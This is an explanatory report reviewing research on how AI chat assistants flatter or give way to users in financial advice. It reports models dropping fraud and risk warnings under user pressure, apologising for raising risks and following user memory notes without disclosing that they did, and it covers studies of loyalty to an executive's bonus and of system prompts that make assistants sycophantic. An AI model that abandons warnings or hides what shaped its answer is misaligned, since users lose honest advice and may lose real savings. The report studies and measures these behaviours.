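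The test covered seven models, with 20 conversations per model for every combination, or 3,360 in total. GPT-4o scored each warning from 0 to 5, where 3 meant a clear warning that identified the risks and 5 meant an unambiguous warning of fraud.

On the six frauds, the strength of the first warning averaged 4.64 for keen users and 4.57 for neutral ones. The difference is tiny, and it is in the opposite direction from Powdthavee's prediction that enthusiasm would soften the warnings. Models went from not endorsing an investment to endorsing it in only 9 of 3,350 observations, or 0.27%.

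A warning can still weaken a lot without becoming an endorsement. GPT-4o mini's average warning fell by 2.33 points after the second message, from a strong warning to moderate caution. In one conversation about the Madoff-like fund, the model dropped its warning after the user claimed to have done more research, and it offered a checklist for going ahead. Llama 3.3's warnings fell by 0.79 points and GPT-4o's by 0.52, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger.

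It is unclear how much of the decline came from the pressure, because every user pushed in the second message and none asked a neutral follow-up question for comparison. A model that has just listed five red flags may not repeat them all, whatever the user says. The differences between models are better evidence, because all seven received the same kinds of message.

The wording of the third message had a larger effect. The warnings became stronger when users asked for a specific reason not to go ahead, and weakened further when users said they felt strongly and asked what it would take for the model to support them. Powdthavee treats this comparison as exploratory, but it suggests that Dana would do better to ask her assistant for objections than for support.

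The opening questions probably also made it easier for the models to give warnings, since every user asked about red flags. Someone as certain as Dana might only ask how to buy the stock. The main experiment also used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its assistant. In a follow-up, Powdthavee told four of the models to be encouraging and to match users' enthusiasm. Their warnings to keen users about the frauds became 0.44 points weaker, although every reply still included a warning.

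The endorsement figures depend heavily on which model scores the replies. Powdthavee had a newer Claude model rescore 250 of them, deliberately overrepresenting borderline cases. Its scores always matched GPT-4o's on whether a reply contained a warning, but it classified 20% of the replies as endorsements, compared with GPT-4o's 3.2%. The finding that models kept warning is therefore better supported than the finding that they almost never endorsed anything.

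### People in the same role

Powdthavee also asked 1,201 American adults to act as the adviser on one investment each. They endorsed frauds 13.3% of the time when the investor was neutral and 14.1% when the investor was keen, whereas none of the models' first replies endorsed one. The investor's enthusiasm made almost no difference to the human advisers either, so these advisers' main problem was failing to recognise a fraud.

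People endorsed the medium-risk products 41% of the time and the models 0.5%. But the models also endorsed the ordinary funds less often than people did, 44% of the time compared with 78%, even though they gave almost no warnings about those funds. Part of the models' good record on frauds may therefore come from a general reluctance to recommend any investment.

After the second message, 16% to 26% of the people who had warned about a fraud reported that they no longer did, depending on the type of fraud and the opening. For models the range was 0% to 8%. The two ranges are not fully comparable, because people described their own replies while GPT-4o judged the models'. When GPT-4o judged the written replies of people advising keen investors, it found that 4% to 12% had dropped their warning, compared with the 16% to 17% who reported doing so. The GPT-4o figures exclude more than a quarter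 of participants, whose second replies contained no usable advice.

These advisers were lay people, although most scored well on a test of financial literacy. They reasonably represent the friend Dana might ask, but not licensed advisers. Licensed advisers know more and, as the audit of commission-paid advisers showed, have their own reasons to encourage a client's mistakes.

### Why a clear fraud is an easy case

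One of the frauds was a cryptocurrency trading program that promised 15% a month. At that rate, $10,000 becomes about $53,500 in a year and $44 million in five. A model can use arithmetic to reject the offer without knowing anything about the company. The scheme also resembles published descriptions of fraud. Powdthavee suggests that safety training may override any tendency to please when the danger is this obvious, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

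Later research supports the idea that models resist best when a claim is easy to check. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models 200 questions and then pushed a wrong answer, or a particular opinion, for three turns. With extended reasoning switched off, the models had adopted the user's position by the end in these shares of conversations:

| What the user pushed | Models that gave way |
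|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a well-established factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer that one clue in a puzzle disproves | 6.4% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| A wrong answer that takes many clues to disprove | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Whether a model gave way depended far more on the kind of question than on how the user pushed, and emotional appeals worked no better than plain repetition. Much of the failure on hard puzzles came from models that could not solve them in the first place. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, stopped giving way on those puzzles entirely when they could reason at length.

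Dana's claim is harder to dismiss than the trading program's. A 7% chance of doubling makes her certainty unreasonable, but no single fact about the company rules it out. Her plan to buy the stock is also partly a personal choice. The personal choices in the study concerned mental health, so the 77% figure is not an estimate for investments. Still, the pattern suggests that an assistant could refuse to say that the stock will double and then support her decision to buy.

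The medium-risk products are closer to her situation. Gemini's first warnings about them averaged 1.93, below the minimum acceptable score of 3 that Powdthavee had set, while Claude's averaged 3.60 and DeepSeek's 3.48. Gemini's warnings were weak before anyone pushed, so the problem looks more like poor judgement of risk than sycophancy. The two judges agreed less about the strength of warnings for medium-risk products than for frauds.

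Even these products are easier to assess than an ordinary overpriced stock. Their descriptions stated the main dangers, such as the lack of a regulator or a past fall of 60%, so a model only had to pick them out. An overpriced company can be profitable, well run and properly regulated, so a model can detect the overpricing only by working out what the company is worth.

The scoring would also miss this problem. A reply telling Dana that technology shares are volatile counts as a warning, but it gives her no reason to doubt that this one will double. Powdthavee's main tests of enthusiasm covered only the frauds, so they don't show whether a keen user gets a softer warning about a medium-risk product.

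*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested how models respond to plans that are unwise but not fraudulent. Sixty models went through scripted conversations in which a user restated a demand over four messages. One user was quitting work to day-trade, another was signing a five-year shop lease for three and a half times last month's revenue, and a third was leaving nursing school in the final semester to run an online shop. Newer models gave way less often, but across all the models tested, the model gave way at some point in 45% of the lease conversations and 83% of the nursing-school ones.

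With the day-trader, models gave way only in the third or fourth reply. In 86% of those cases, they took back their warning without endorsing the plan. Parikh counted that as giving way, although he accepts that a reasonable person might also take back the warning.

The tests included models released in September 2026. GPT-6 Sol warned the nursing student twice, then apologised for focusing on the risks when the student asked it to be happy for them. All nine OpenAI models from 2026 gave way in both runs of this conversation, as did Claude Opus 5.5. Seven of the OpenAI models gave way in no other conversation, and earlier Claude models from version 4.5 onwards had held firm throughout. With only two runs per model, these results are better evidence of the general pattern than of how any one model behaves. A similar apology to Dana could remove a doubt that would have stopped her, even if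 the model said nothing false about the stock.

### Notes about what the user prefers

Zhao and colleagues used questions with definite answers. In FinanceBench, a model receives extracts from company filings and answers questions about them. In Finance Agent, it has to find the documents itself with search tools before calculating anything.

The researchers applied three kinds of pressure. In a rebuttal, the user told the model that its answer was wrong and asked it to try again. In a contradiction, the user also proposed a wrong answer. (The paper swaps these two terms in one place; the definitions here follow its description of the experiment.) In the preference test, the model received a note about the user instead of an objection. Another model had written the note to conflict with the right answer. One note, for a question about the growth of the software company Palantir, described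 a senior analyst who believed the figure was 15% to 17% a year and had complained about AI assistants that gave higher figures.

The models' accuracy on FinanceBench was:

| Model | No pressure | Rebuttal | Contradiction | Conflicting preference | Preference, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 83% | 83% | 84% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 72% | 45% | 45% or 62% | 71% |
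| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 74% | 76% | 27% | 60% |
| GLM-4.7 | 81% | 73% | 70% | 27% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% | 65% |

Average accuracy fell from about 84% to 77% after a rebuttal, 71% after a contradiction and 38% with a conflicting preference. The 38% average uses the lower of the paper's two figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in that condition. Harmless notes, such as that the user likes short answers, left accuracy at 83%, so the conflict caused the drop rather than the additional text.

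On Finance Agent, the contrast was much weaker. Average accuracy was 52% without pressure, 44% after a rebuttal, 37% after a contradiction and 32% with a conflicting preference. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 65% without pressure, 44% after a contradiction and 66% with a conflicting preference. The claim that argument does little harm therefore fits the Claude models less well than GPT-5.2, whose accuracy did not fall in response to argument on either benchmark.

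"Preference" is also a loose description of some of these notes. The one about Palantir contains a competing answer and adds that the analyst can approve or reject AI tools. In another, the user's team uses a simplified formula to calculate how long Amazon takes to pay its suppliers. An assistant might be right to use that formula, as long as it said so.

The researchers also checked whether replies disclosed that a note had affected the answer. On FinanceBench, 23% to 49% of replies did so when the note was in the prompt. When the note came from a memory tool during Finance Agent tasks, the rate was 2% or lower for GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models. Some of the answers without a disclosure may not have been affected, but a user would have no way to tell if the assistant had followed an old note without disclosing it.

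### Filtering and other remedies

Zhao and colleagues' main remedy was an input filter, a second model that reads the input first and removes anything that might bias the answer. On FinanceBench, filtering raised average accuracy with conflicting preferences from 38% to 65%, recovering just over half of the loss. On Finance Agent, it raised accuracy from 32% to 42%, recovering about half. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the filter model's limits and to the technical content of the notes, which made the bias hard to recognise.

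Filtering would be harder for personal advice. A filter should remove Dana's certainty that the stock will double and keep the fact that she has $50,000 and no other reserve. But if she writes that she can live with a large loss, she is both stating what risk she accepts and hinting at the answer she hopes for. The researchers wrote their notes to conflict with the right answer, and they don't report whether the filter removed anything the model needed.

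They also tried attaching a reliability score to each piece of information, with 0.05 for the misleading note and 0.95 for the relevant documents. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 55% to 83%, close to its normal level, but did not help GPT-5 Nano. The method also requires someone to know in advance which information is misleading. Fine-tuning a small open model on examples that included misleading notes raised its accuracy only from 36% to 38%.

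In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight older models whether a fictional company should cut its spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target, but nobody asked the models to protect it. When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an additional 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to an outside auditor. The difference was only borderline significant.

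In a follow-up, So and Imas told four of the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation. This reduced the effect of the bonus from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general instruction to identify conflicts before recommending anything helped less, and its benefit was less certain. The equivalent for a financial assistant might be to tell it that the user's confidence is not evidence about the stock, though So and Imas did not test anything like this.

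### Why background can matter more than argument

Zhao and colleagues' notes changed models' answers much more than the enthusiasm of Powdthavee's investors did, probably because of what the notes contained. Enthusiasm has no bearing on whether a fund is a fraud, so a model can ignore it, but a note about how the user's firm defines a ratio looks like part of the task. Timing is a less likely explanation, because Powdthavee's investors also expressed their enthusiasm before the model answered, and it made no difference.

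Profiles that describe a person without supplying a wrong answer have smaller effects. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user before questions written to elicit inappropriate agreement. The profile raised such agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Someone else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, the model whose fraud warnings had also fallen sharply.

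The effect of the profile shrank to about 4 points when a long, unrelated conversation separated the profile from the question. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of those who seemed open to it. Dana might therefore get a better answer just by saying she wants to hear objections.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect using two weeks of real conversation history from 38 people. Agreement increased most when models had a memory profile of the user. This is some reason to worry about an assistant that stores Dana's enthusiasm from last month, although neither study measured the effect on investment advice.

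Opinions in documents can influence models in a similar way. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models' ratings of companies followed an analyst's rating more closely when the report they read included that rating. If Dana pastes in a report that recommends buying her stock, the assistant may agree with her partly because of that recommendation.

A model's advice also depends on whether the system prompt describes the user's outlook or tells the model to share it. In an example from *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026), a model playing an investor who only buys shares read eight passages about a company and recommended buying. Playing a short-seller, who profits when prices fall, it read the same passages and recommended selling. When the researchers attributed these outlooks to the user instead and kept the assistant neutral, it recommended holding the stock both times.

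Some background should change the advice. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on the profiles of 800 real households. A survey had asked each household twice, two years apart, how much financial risk it would take, and 41% of people in the survey had changed their answer. When the researchers changed only that answer in the prompt, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points for the households whose answers differed. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by at most 4 points.

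Following a client's stated risk tolerance isn't sycophancy, but what people say about their tolerance often changes for reasons unrelated to their finances, such as their mood that day. Warning the models that these answers are unreliable made the advice steadier, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for people who had refused all risk.

A clarifying question worked much better. When clients in a scripted test changed an answer by one level, the recommended share moved by 33.5 points on average, or $16,750 of Dana's $50,000. If the adviser asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake, the difference fell to 1.9 points, or $950. If the client said the change was deliberate, the models followed it slightly more strongly than without the question. So if Dana had become bolder because she was sure of her stock, she would confirm her answer and the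 models would follow it.

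## An agreeable adviser in 30 decisions: the Carnegie Mellon experiment

Experiments have had mixed results on whether a chatbot's agreement changes what people believe or do. In some, agreeable chatbots hardened people's views about personal conflicts and politics. But Conlon and Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University found, in an experiment covering 30 kinds of decision, that a measurably sycophantic chatbot made people's choices less extreme on average.

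### Conflicts and politics

The Stanford work on personal conflicts that O'Brien described is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Its best-known result, that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, is easy to misread. On everyday requests for advice, human replies that took a side endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The Decoder reports a range of 38 to 55 points across models. The 49% seems to be an average of the 48-point gap and the models' endorsement rates on two harder sets of messages. The models endorsed 51% of Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts.

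Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments to find out how such replies affect people. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an endorsing or a critical chatbot over eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

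People who received endorsement rated themselves 1.6 to 2.1 points more in the right in the imagined disputes, and 1.0 point more in the real ones. They were also less willing to make amends, by 1.0 to 1.3 points in the imagined disputes and 0.5 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received criticism.

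These effects are large, but there was no comparison group that went without a conversation. The ratings after real conflicts averaged roughly 5.2 with endorsement and 4.2 with criticism. If people would have rated themselves 5.2 without any advice, endorsement had no effect and the whole difference came from criticism. The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

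Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, did include a comparison group, whose members chatted about cats and dogs. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants. In the first, according to PsyPost, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a standard GPT-4o, a version told to validate their views, or a version told to question them. The second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

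The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones did the opposite. The validating chatbots also raised people's opinions of themselves relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. That is close to overconfidence, though the traits did not include investing skill. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the standard models had no effect on political attitudes and that even the instructed chatbots changed attitudes only sometimes.

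### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann studied choices instead of attitudes. They took their 30 tasks from an earlier study, so they could not pick ones likely to produce a particular result. The tasks ranged from sharing money with a stranger to estimating a tax bill. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults did ten tasks each, knowing that the researchers would carry out one of their decisions for real. Each task had four steps:

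1. The participant read the problem and answered two questions to show that they understood it.
2. They chose one of two leanings, such as investing more in a stock fund or keeping more in savings.
3. The software gave them, at random, no conversation, a conversation with an ordinary chatbot, or one with a more sycophantic chatbot.
4. They made a final choice and said how certain they were that it was right.

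Conversations lasted about three minutes. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and shared a system prompt that asked for a friendly conversation and short replies. The researchers also instructed the more sycophantic version to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, check the transcripts against a list of 201 arguments for and against the various choices. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported that leaning. With the added instruction, the figures rose to 59 points and 77%. In a sample of conversations, research assistants agreed with Claude 79% of the time about which arguments appeared, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

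The main outcome was polarisation, the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. "Up" is the leaning towards a higher number, such as more money in the fund:

change in polarisation = (change among people leaning up) − (change among people leaning down)

After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people leaning up chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than similar people who had no conversation, and people leaning down chose 0.103 higher. (A standard deviation here measures how widely choices on a task normally vary.) The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by 0.216, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without a conversation. For example, if people leaning towards the fund would have invested $700 on average without a conversation and the others $300, the averages after one would be about $660 and $340.

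The appendix gives results for confidence and accuracy as well. All figures below are in standard deviations, compared with no conversation:

| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between opposing groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between their confidence in the "up" answer | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, where a task had a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
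| Certainty about the final choice, same tasks | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The added instruction removed about 85% of the moderating effect on choices, so sycophancy clearly influenced people. But the instruction did not make choices more polarised than they would have been without a chatbot, because the remaining effect of 0.03 is indistinguishable from zero.

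Few researchers expected this. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices closer together and that its sycophancy would work against this effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot moderated people because it told them things they had overlooked. Extra thinking time is unlikely to explain this, since conversations with the more sycophantic chatbot lasted just as long and produced no clear moderation. Random mistakes could also bring the two groups closer, but they would not reduce errors on the tasks with right answers.

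Part of the headline figure comes from how the researchers measured choices in three yes-or-no tasks. For people leaning towards "yes", almost the only possible change is to "no", so any change of mind narrows the gap. When the researchers used participants' certainty instead of their choice in those tasks, the average effect fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 but remained statistically significant.

### The tasks about risk, saving and investing

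Five of the tasks were financial. Participants divided $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, forecast the S&P 500 over three years, chose between money now and slightly more in a week, estimated a tax bill, and said how much extra they would pay to lease a hybrid car. Seven tasks involved risk, including the stock fund task, two lotteries and a business facing uncertain demand.

The results for these groups use certainty for the yes-or-no tasks:

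| Tasks | Change among people leaning up | Change among people leaning down | Gap, ordinary chatbot | Gap, more sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.08 | +0.06 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Five financial | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Seven involving risk | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.09 | +0.05 |

The middle two columns show the ordinary chatbot's effect on the gap. The effect was only borderline significant for the financial tasks and could easily be due to chance for the risky ones. Neither group of tasks differed reliably from the remaining tasks. Pricing two bags of coffee was the only task in which the ordinary chatbot pushed choices apart, and that effect was only borderline significant.

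The most relevant result for Dana is that people who leaned up in the financial tasks moved down by 0.17 on average, and by 0.19 when the chatbot was trying to make them feel confident. Leaning up was the bolder or more optimistic position for the stock fund and the S&P 500 forecast, but in the other three tasks it meant waiting for the money, expecting a higher tax bill or paying more for the car. Because the average combines all five tasks, it suggests but doesn't establish that the conversations restrained optimistic investors.

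Two transcripts from the stock-fund task show how a chatbot can agree with someone while suggesting a more moderate choice. A participant leaning towards the fund asked the more sycophantic chatbot what to do if the market performed badly. Its suggestions included splitting the money evenly, and the participant invested $650. Another participant, who preferred savings, told the ordinary chatbot that a 15% fall would bother them. It approved of their caution but proposed keeping a small part in the fund, and they invested $200. It is unknown how much either would have invested without the chatbot.

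The money at stake was also tiny. If the software selected the stock-fund decision for payment, the participant received the portfolio's value a year later divided by 350, so the $1,000 was worth about $2.86. Earning 5% in the fund instead of 2% in savings would have added about nine cents. Participants therefore had much less reason than Dana to feel excited about the investment, or to resist advice that dampened that excitement.

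### Whether people prefer flattery

If users prefer agreement, companies have a commercial reason to supply it. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. In experiments with imagined and real conflicts, they were also 13% more willing to return to a chatbot that endorsed them. Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred validating chatbots to ones that challenged them.

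In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants preferred the less sycophantic version by a very small margin. They rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The last difference is only borderline significant. GPT-5.2's advantage over GPT-4o was several times as large on every measure.

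The findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng's participants saw either agreement or criticism, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's saw either ordinary or stronger agreement. People may like being agreed with up to a point that current chatbots have already reached. Companies would then have little reason to increase or reduce sycophancy.

Evidence from other models is consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 54 more models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About two thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version told to build confidence. Sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and the rise could be due to chance. At that rate, typical models would take about ten years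 to reach the level of the version told to build confidence.

This test covered only first replies, so a model that starts with a balanced answer and abandons it when the user objects would score well. The paper dates from May 2026 and doesn't cover models released later that year.

Users are unlikely to correct for a chatbot's agreement, because they often don't recognise it as bias. Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Cheng's participants often called a chatbot that echoed them "objective" or "fair". In the 30 tasks, people who listed sycophancy among AI's drawbacks responded to the ordinary chatbot much as everyone else did.

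### Certainty that good and bad advice both produce

Conlon and Schwardmann treat participants' greater certainty as a sign that they found the conversations informative. But wrong advice can also make people more certain, as Shaw and Nave (2026) showed in *Thinking—fast, slow, and artificial*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their results.

In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers varied whether its advice was correct. Correct advice improved participants' scores, while faulty advice lowered them below the scores of people without an assistant. Consulting the assistant raised participants' confidence even when it led them to the wrong answer.

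Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgement. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) contrasts it with cognitive offloading, which means deliberately handing a limited task to a tool. For example, an investor who asks an assistant to add up a chip maker's debts is offloading, while one who asks whether to buy the stock and accepts the answer without checking it is surrendering.

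The faulty assistant gave a wrong answer to a puzzle whatever the participant thought, so it was not necessarily sycophantic. Sycophancy may make surrender more tempting, because someone whose own view matches the assistant's has less reason to check the answer, but Shaw and Nave did not test this.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that people's certainty reflects only the information they receive. On tasks without a right answer, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one did, although a smaller share of its arguments went against the participant's leaning. On tasks with a right answer, it raised certainty about as much as the ordinary chatbot did, but the evidence that it improved accuracy was weaker. Its effect on errors was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks.

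### How the findings can all be true

Much depends on whether the chatbot has something useful to add. In a personal conflict, it is given only one side of the story, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. In a debate about gun control, most people have already heard the main arguments. But participants in the 30 tasks had first seen each problem only minutes before, and 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against their leaning.

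One overlooked objection can matter more than several familiar points in favour. The formal models, in which one-sided evidence steadily raises a user's confidence, don't account for this because they give every fact the same weight. The ordinary chatbot moderated choices almost twice as much among people who had at first misunderstood the task, which fits this explanation, though the difference could be due to chance.

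The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap between opposing groups' choices roughly unchanged, but it widened the gap in their confidence by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 15%. People leaning toward the higher answer became surer that it was right, while people leaning toward the lower answer became less sure that the higher one was right. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing reinforcement, and it agrees with what Cheng and Rathje found about attitudes. The ordinary chatbot did not widen the confidence gap and may have narrowed it slightly.

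A chatbot's effect also depends on its instructions. Standard models left political attitudes unchanged and moderated choices in the 30 tasks, while harmful effects on conviction appeared when researchers told a chatbot to take the user's side. At least one of these instructed chatbots behaved realistically, since the sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment on conflicts endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did. That experiment had no comparison group without a conversation, so it shows that endorsement and criticism lead to different beliefs, but not how far endorsement alone moves them.

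### What would carry over to Dana

Dana has probably thought a lot about demand for chips and little about having no other reserve. An ordinary chatbot might tell her mostly what she wants to hear and still mention the danger of putting 60% of her savings into one company. If that objection is new to her, the conversation could improve her decision despite the flattery. Regular use of AI would not necessarily make her more vulnerable, since the moderating effect was larger among people who used it at least weekly (0.26 standard deviations) than among the others (0.10).

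Moderation could still leave Dana with a reckless plan. Suppose she would invest $30,000 in the stock, a cautious investor would invest nothing, and the conversation closed a fifth of the gap between them, with each moving by the same amount. Dana would then invest about $27,000 and the cautious investor about $3,000. Polarisation measures how far apart people are, so it can fall even if everyone remains too optimistic.

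Dana's belief is also much older and stronger than the leanings in the experiment, which participants expressed by choosing between two options. They had no theory about a company or reputation as a stock picker to defend. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm where a decision touches someone's identity or ego. Dana's case may fall between their savings task and a political argument, so experiments on investment beliefs, including those in Frankfurt and at MIT, are a closer test.

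The company that runs the assistant could also remove the benefit by adding one sentence to the system prompt. The added sentence changed GPT-5.2's effect on polarisation from −0.24 to +0.03, but GPT-4o's only from −0.18 to −0.09. A newer model that follows instructions better may therefore be more useful by default but also easier to make sycophantic. A broker might add such a sentence just to make its assistant sound supportive.

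Even if Dana bought no more stock that day, greater conviction could later lead her to keep her shares after bad news or buy more when the price fell. The participants made each decision once, minutes after the conversation, so the experiment couldn't test for these later effects.

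## Discussing an investment belief and correcting it: experiments in Frankfurt and at MIT

The Carnegie Mellon participants discussed leanings they had formed only minutes earlier, mostly on subjects other than investing. Two studies from 2026 resemble Dana's conversation more closely. Researchers in Frankfurt induced beliefs in people who were about to invest, then let some of them consult a chatbot. Researchers at MIT had a chatbot discuss or dispute people's existing mistaken ideas about investing.

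### A second chance to invest

A search engine lists pages for the reader to combine, whereas a chatbot combines them into one answer. In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment with 374 people to test how this difference affects investment decisions. LeCompte, in *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, describes its two stages.

In the first stage, participants saw only the names of the investments. They could choose an ordinary exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange), a matching fund that selects companies on environmental, social and governance grounds, or cash. In the second stage, they could change their choice after using a keyword search engine, a chatbot or neither, depending on their group. The chatbot was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, shown without an identifying label. Participants who chose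 cash kept their starting money, and those who chose a fund received that sum adjusted for the fund's return.

People with the chatbot were significantly more likely than those in either other group to enter the stock market and stay invested. They also appeared to find investing easier and feel more confident in their choices.

The experiment was small for these comparisons. Three equal groups would have had about 125 people each, and each comparison used only part of a group, because only people who first chose cash could then enter the market and only those who first chose a fund could stay in it. If half of each group had started in cash, the entry rates of two groups would have had to differ by about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. Samples this small reliably reveal only large effects, and estimates of the effects that are detected tend to be too large, so the direction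 of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

Shaw and Nave's experiments with a faulty assistant showed that people can become more confident without understanding better. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and let them decline to answer. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made them more cautious, but still much less cautious than people without the AI. If someone asks Dana whether a particular stock will double within a year, "I don't know" is usually her best answer.

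### Confirmation from a chatbot that isn't biased

The Frankfurt experiment's other main finding was that participants with the chatbot were able to confirm and strengthen the beliefs the researchers had induced. Damm and colleagues stress that the chatbot didn't have to be biased for this to happen, because users can prompt it to validate what they want to believe.

Inducing a belief has an advantage over recruiting people who already hold it, because real enthusiasts may know something about an investment that others don't. But an induced belief is shallow, so a real enthusiast like Dana may look harder for confirmation than the participants did.

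People can seek confirmation without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people's existing beliefs influence the terms they search for. Narrow terms produce narrow results, which give people little reason to change their minds. This happened with both Google and ChatGPT, on subjects including caffeine, crime rates, gas prices and bitcoin.

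Dana might ask her assistant, "What could make this stock double?" An accurate and complete answer would list possible causes, such as a large new order or a rival's production problems, without claiming that any of them will happen. But if she treats the list as a fair sample of the evidence, she will become more confident without good reason, just as she would if a sycophantic assistant had picked the facts for her.

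A model can pass a test for sycophancy and still confirm Dana's belief in this way. Suppose it forecasts an 8% return to both an enthusiast and a neutral user, and neither its tendency to agree nor its bullish default raises that forecast. But Dana never sees the forecast, because she didn't ask for one.

Whether chatbots are worse than search engines in this respect is less clear, because Leung and Urminsky found the narrow search effect on both. A page of search results can include a contrary headline that the user didn't ask for, while a chatbot's answer may contain only what the user requested. That would explain why the Frankfurt researchers connect confirmation-seeking with chatbots in particular, but this explanation is an inference from how the tools work.

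The same research points to a remedy that doesn't rely on the user. PsyPost's *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble* describes two chatbots that Leung and Urminsky built on the same model, one that answered narrowly and one that gave broader answers with pros and cons. People who used the broader chatbot changed their beliefs more. In a related test with search results, people found broader results as relevant and useful as narrow ones, so a company might be able to broaden its assistant's answers without annoying users. If Dana asked such an assistant what could make the stock double, the answer would also cover what could make it fall and how rarely stocks double in a year.

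### When more optimism helps

Many people make the opposite mistake to Dana's and stay out of the stock market when they would be better off in it. Duraj, Grunow and colleagues (2025) interviewed investors and non-investors in Germany, where relatively few people own shares, and checked their findings against a survey of more than 7,000 people. They found a widespread belief that investing requires picking "safe" stocks, avoiding "bad" ones and timing the market. Investing in an index fund requires none of these. A chatbot that explains this makes people more optimistic for a good reason. Such explanations may partly account for the lower perceived difficulty in the Frankfurt experiment.

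Even optimism that the evidence doesn't support can leave someone better off. Omar, another hypothetical investor, has $50,000 and a risk aversion of 3, like Dana, but keeps everything in savings because he expects shares to earn no more than his savings account. If the evidence supports an excess return of 5% a year for a broad index fund with a volatility of 18%, then under Merton's rule he should hold 0.05/(3 × 0.0324), or about 51%, of his money in the fund. Holding none costs him the equivalent of about $640 a year.

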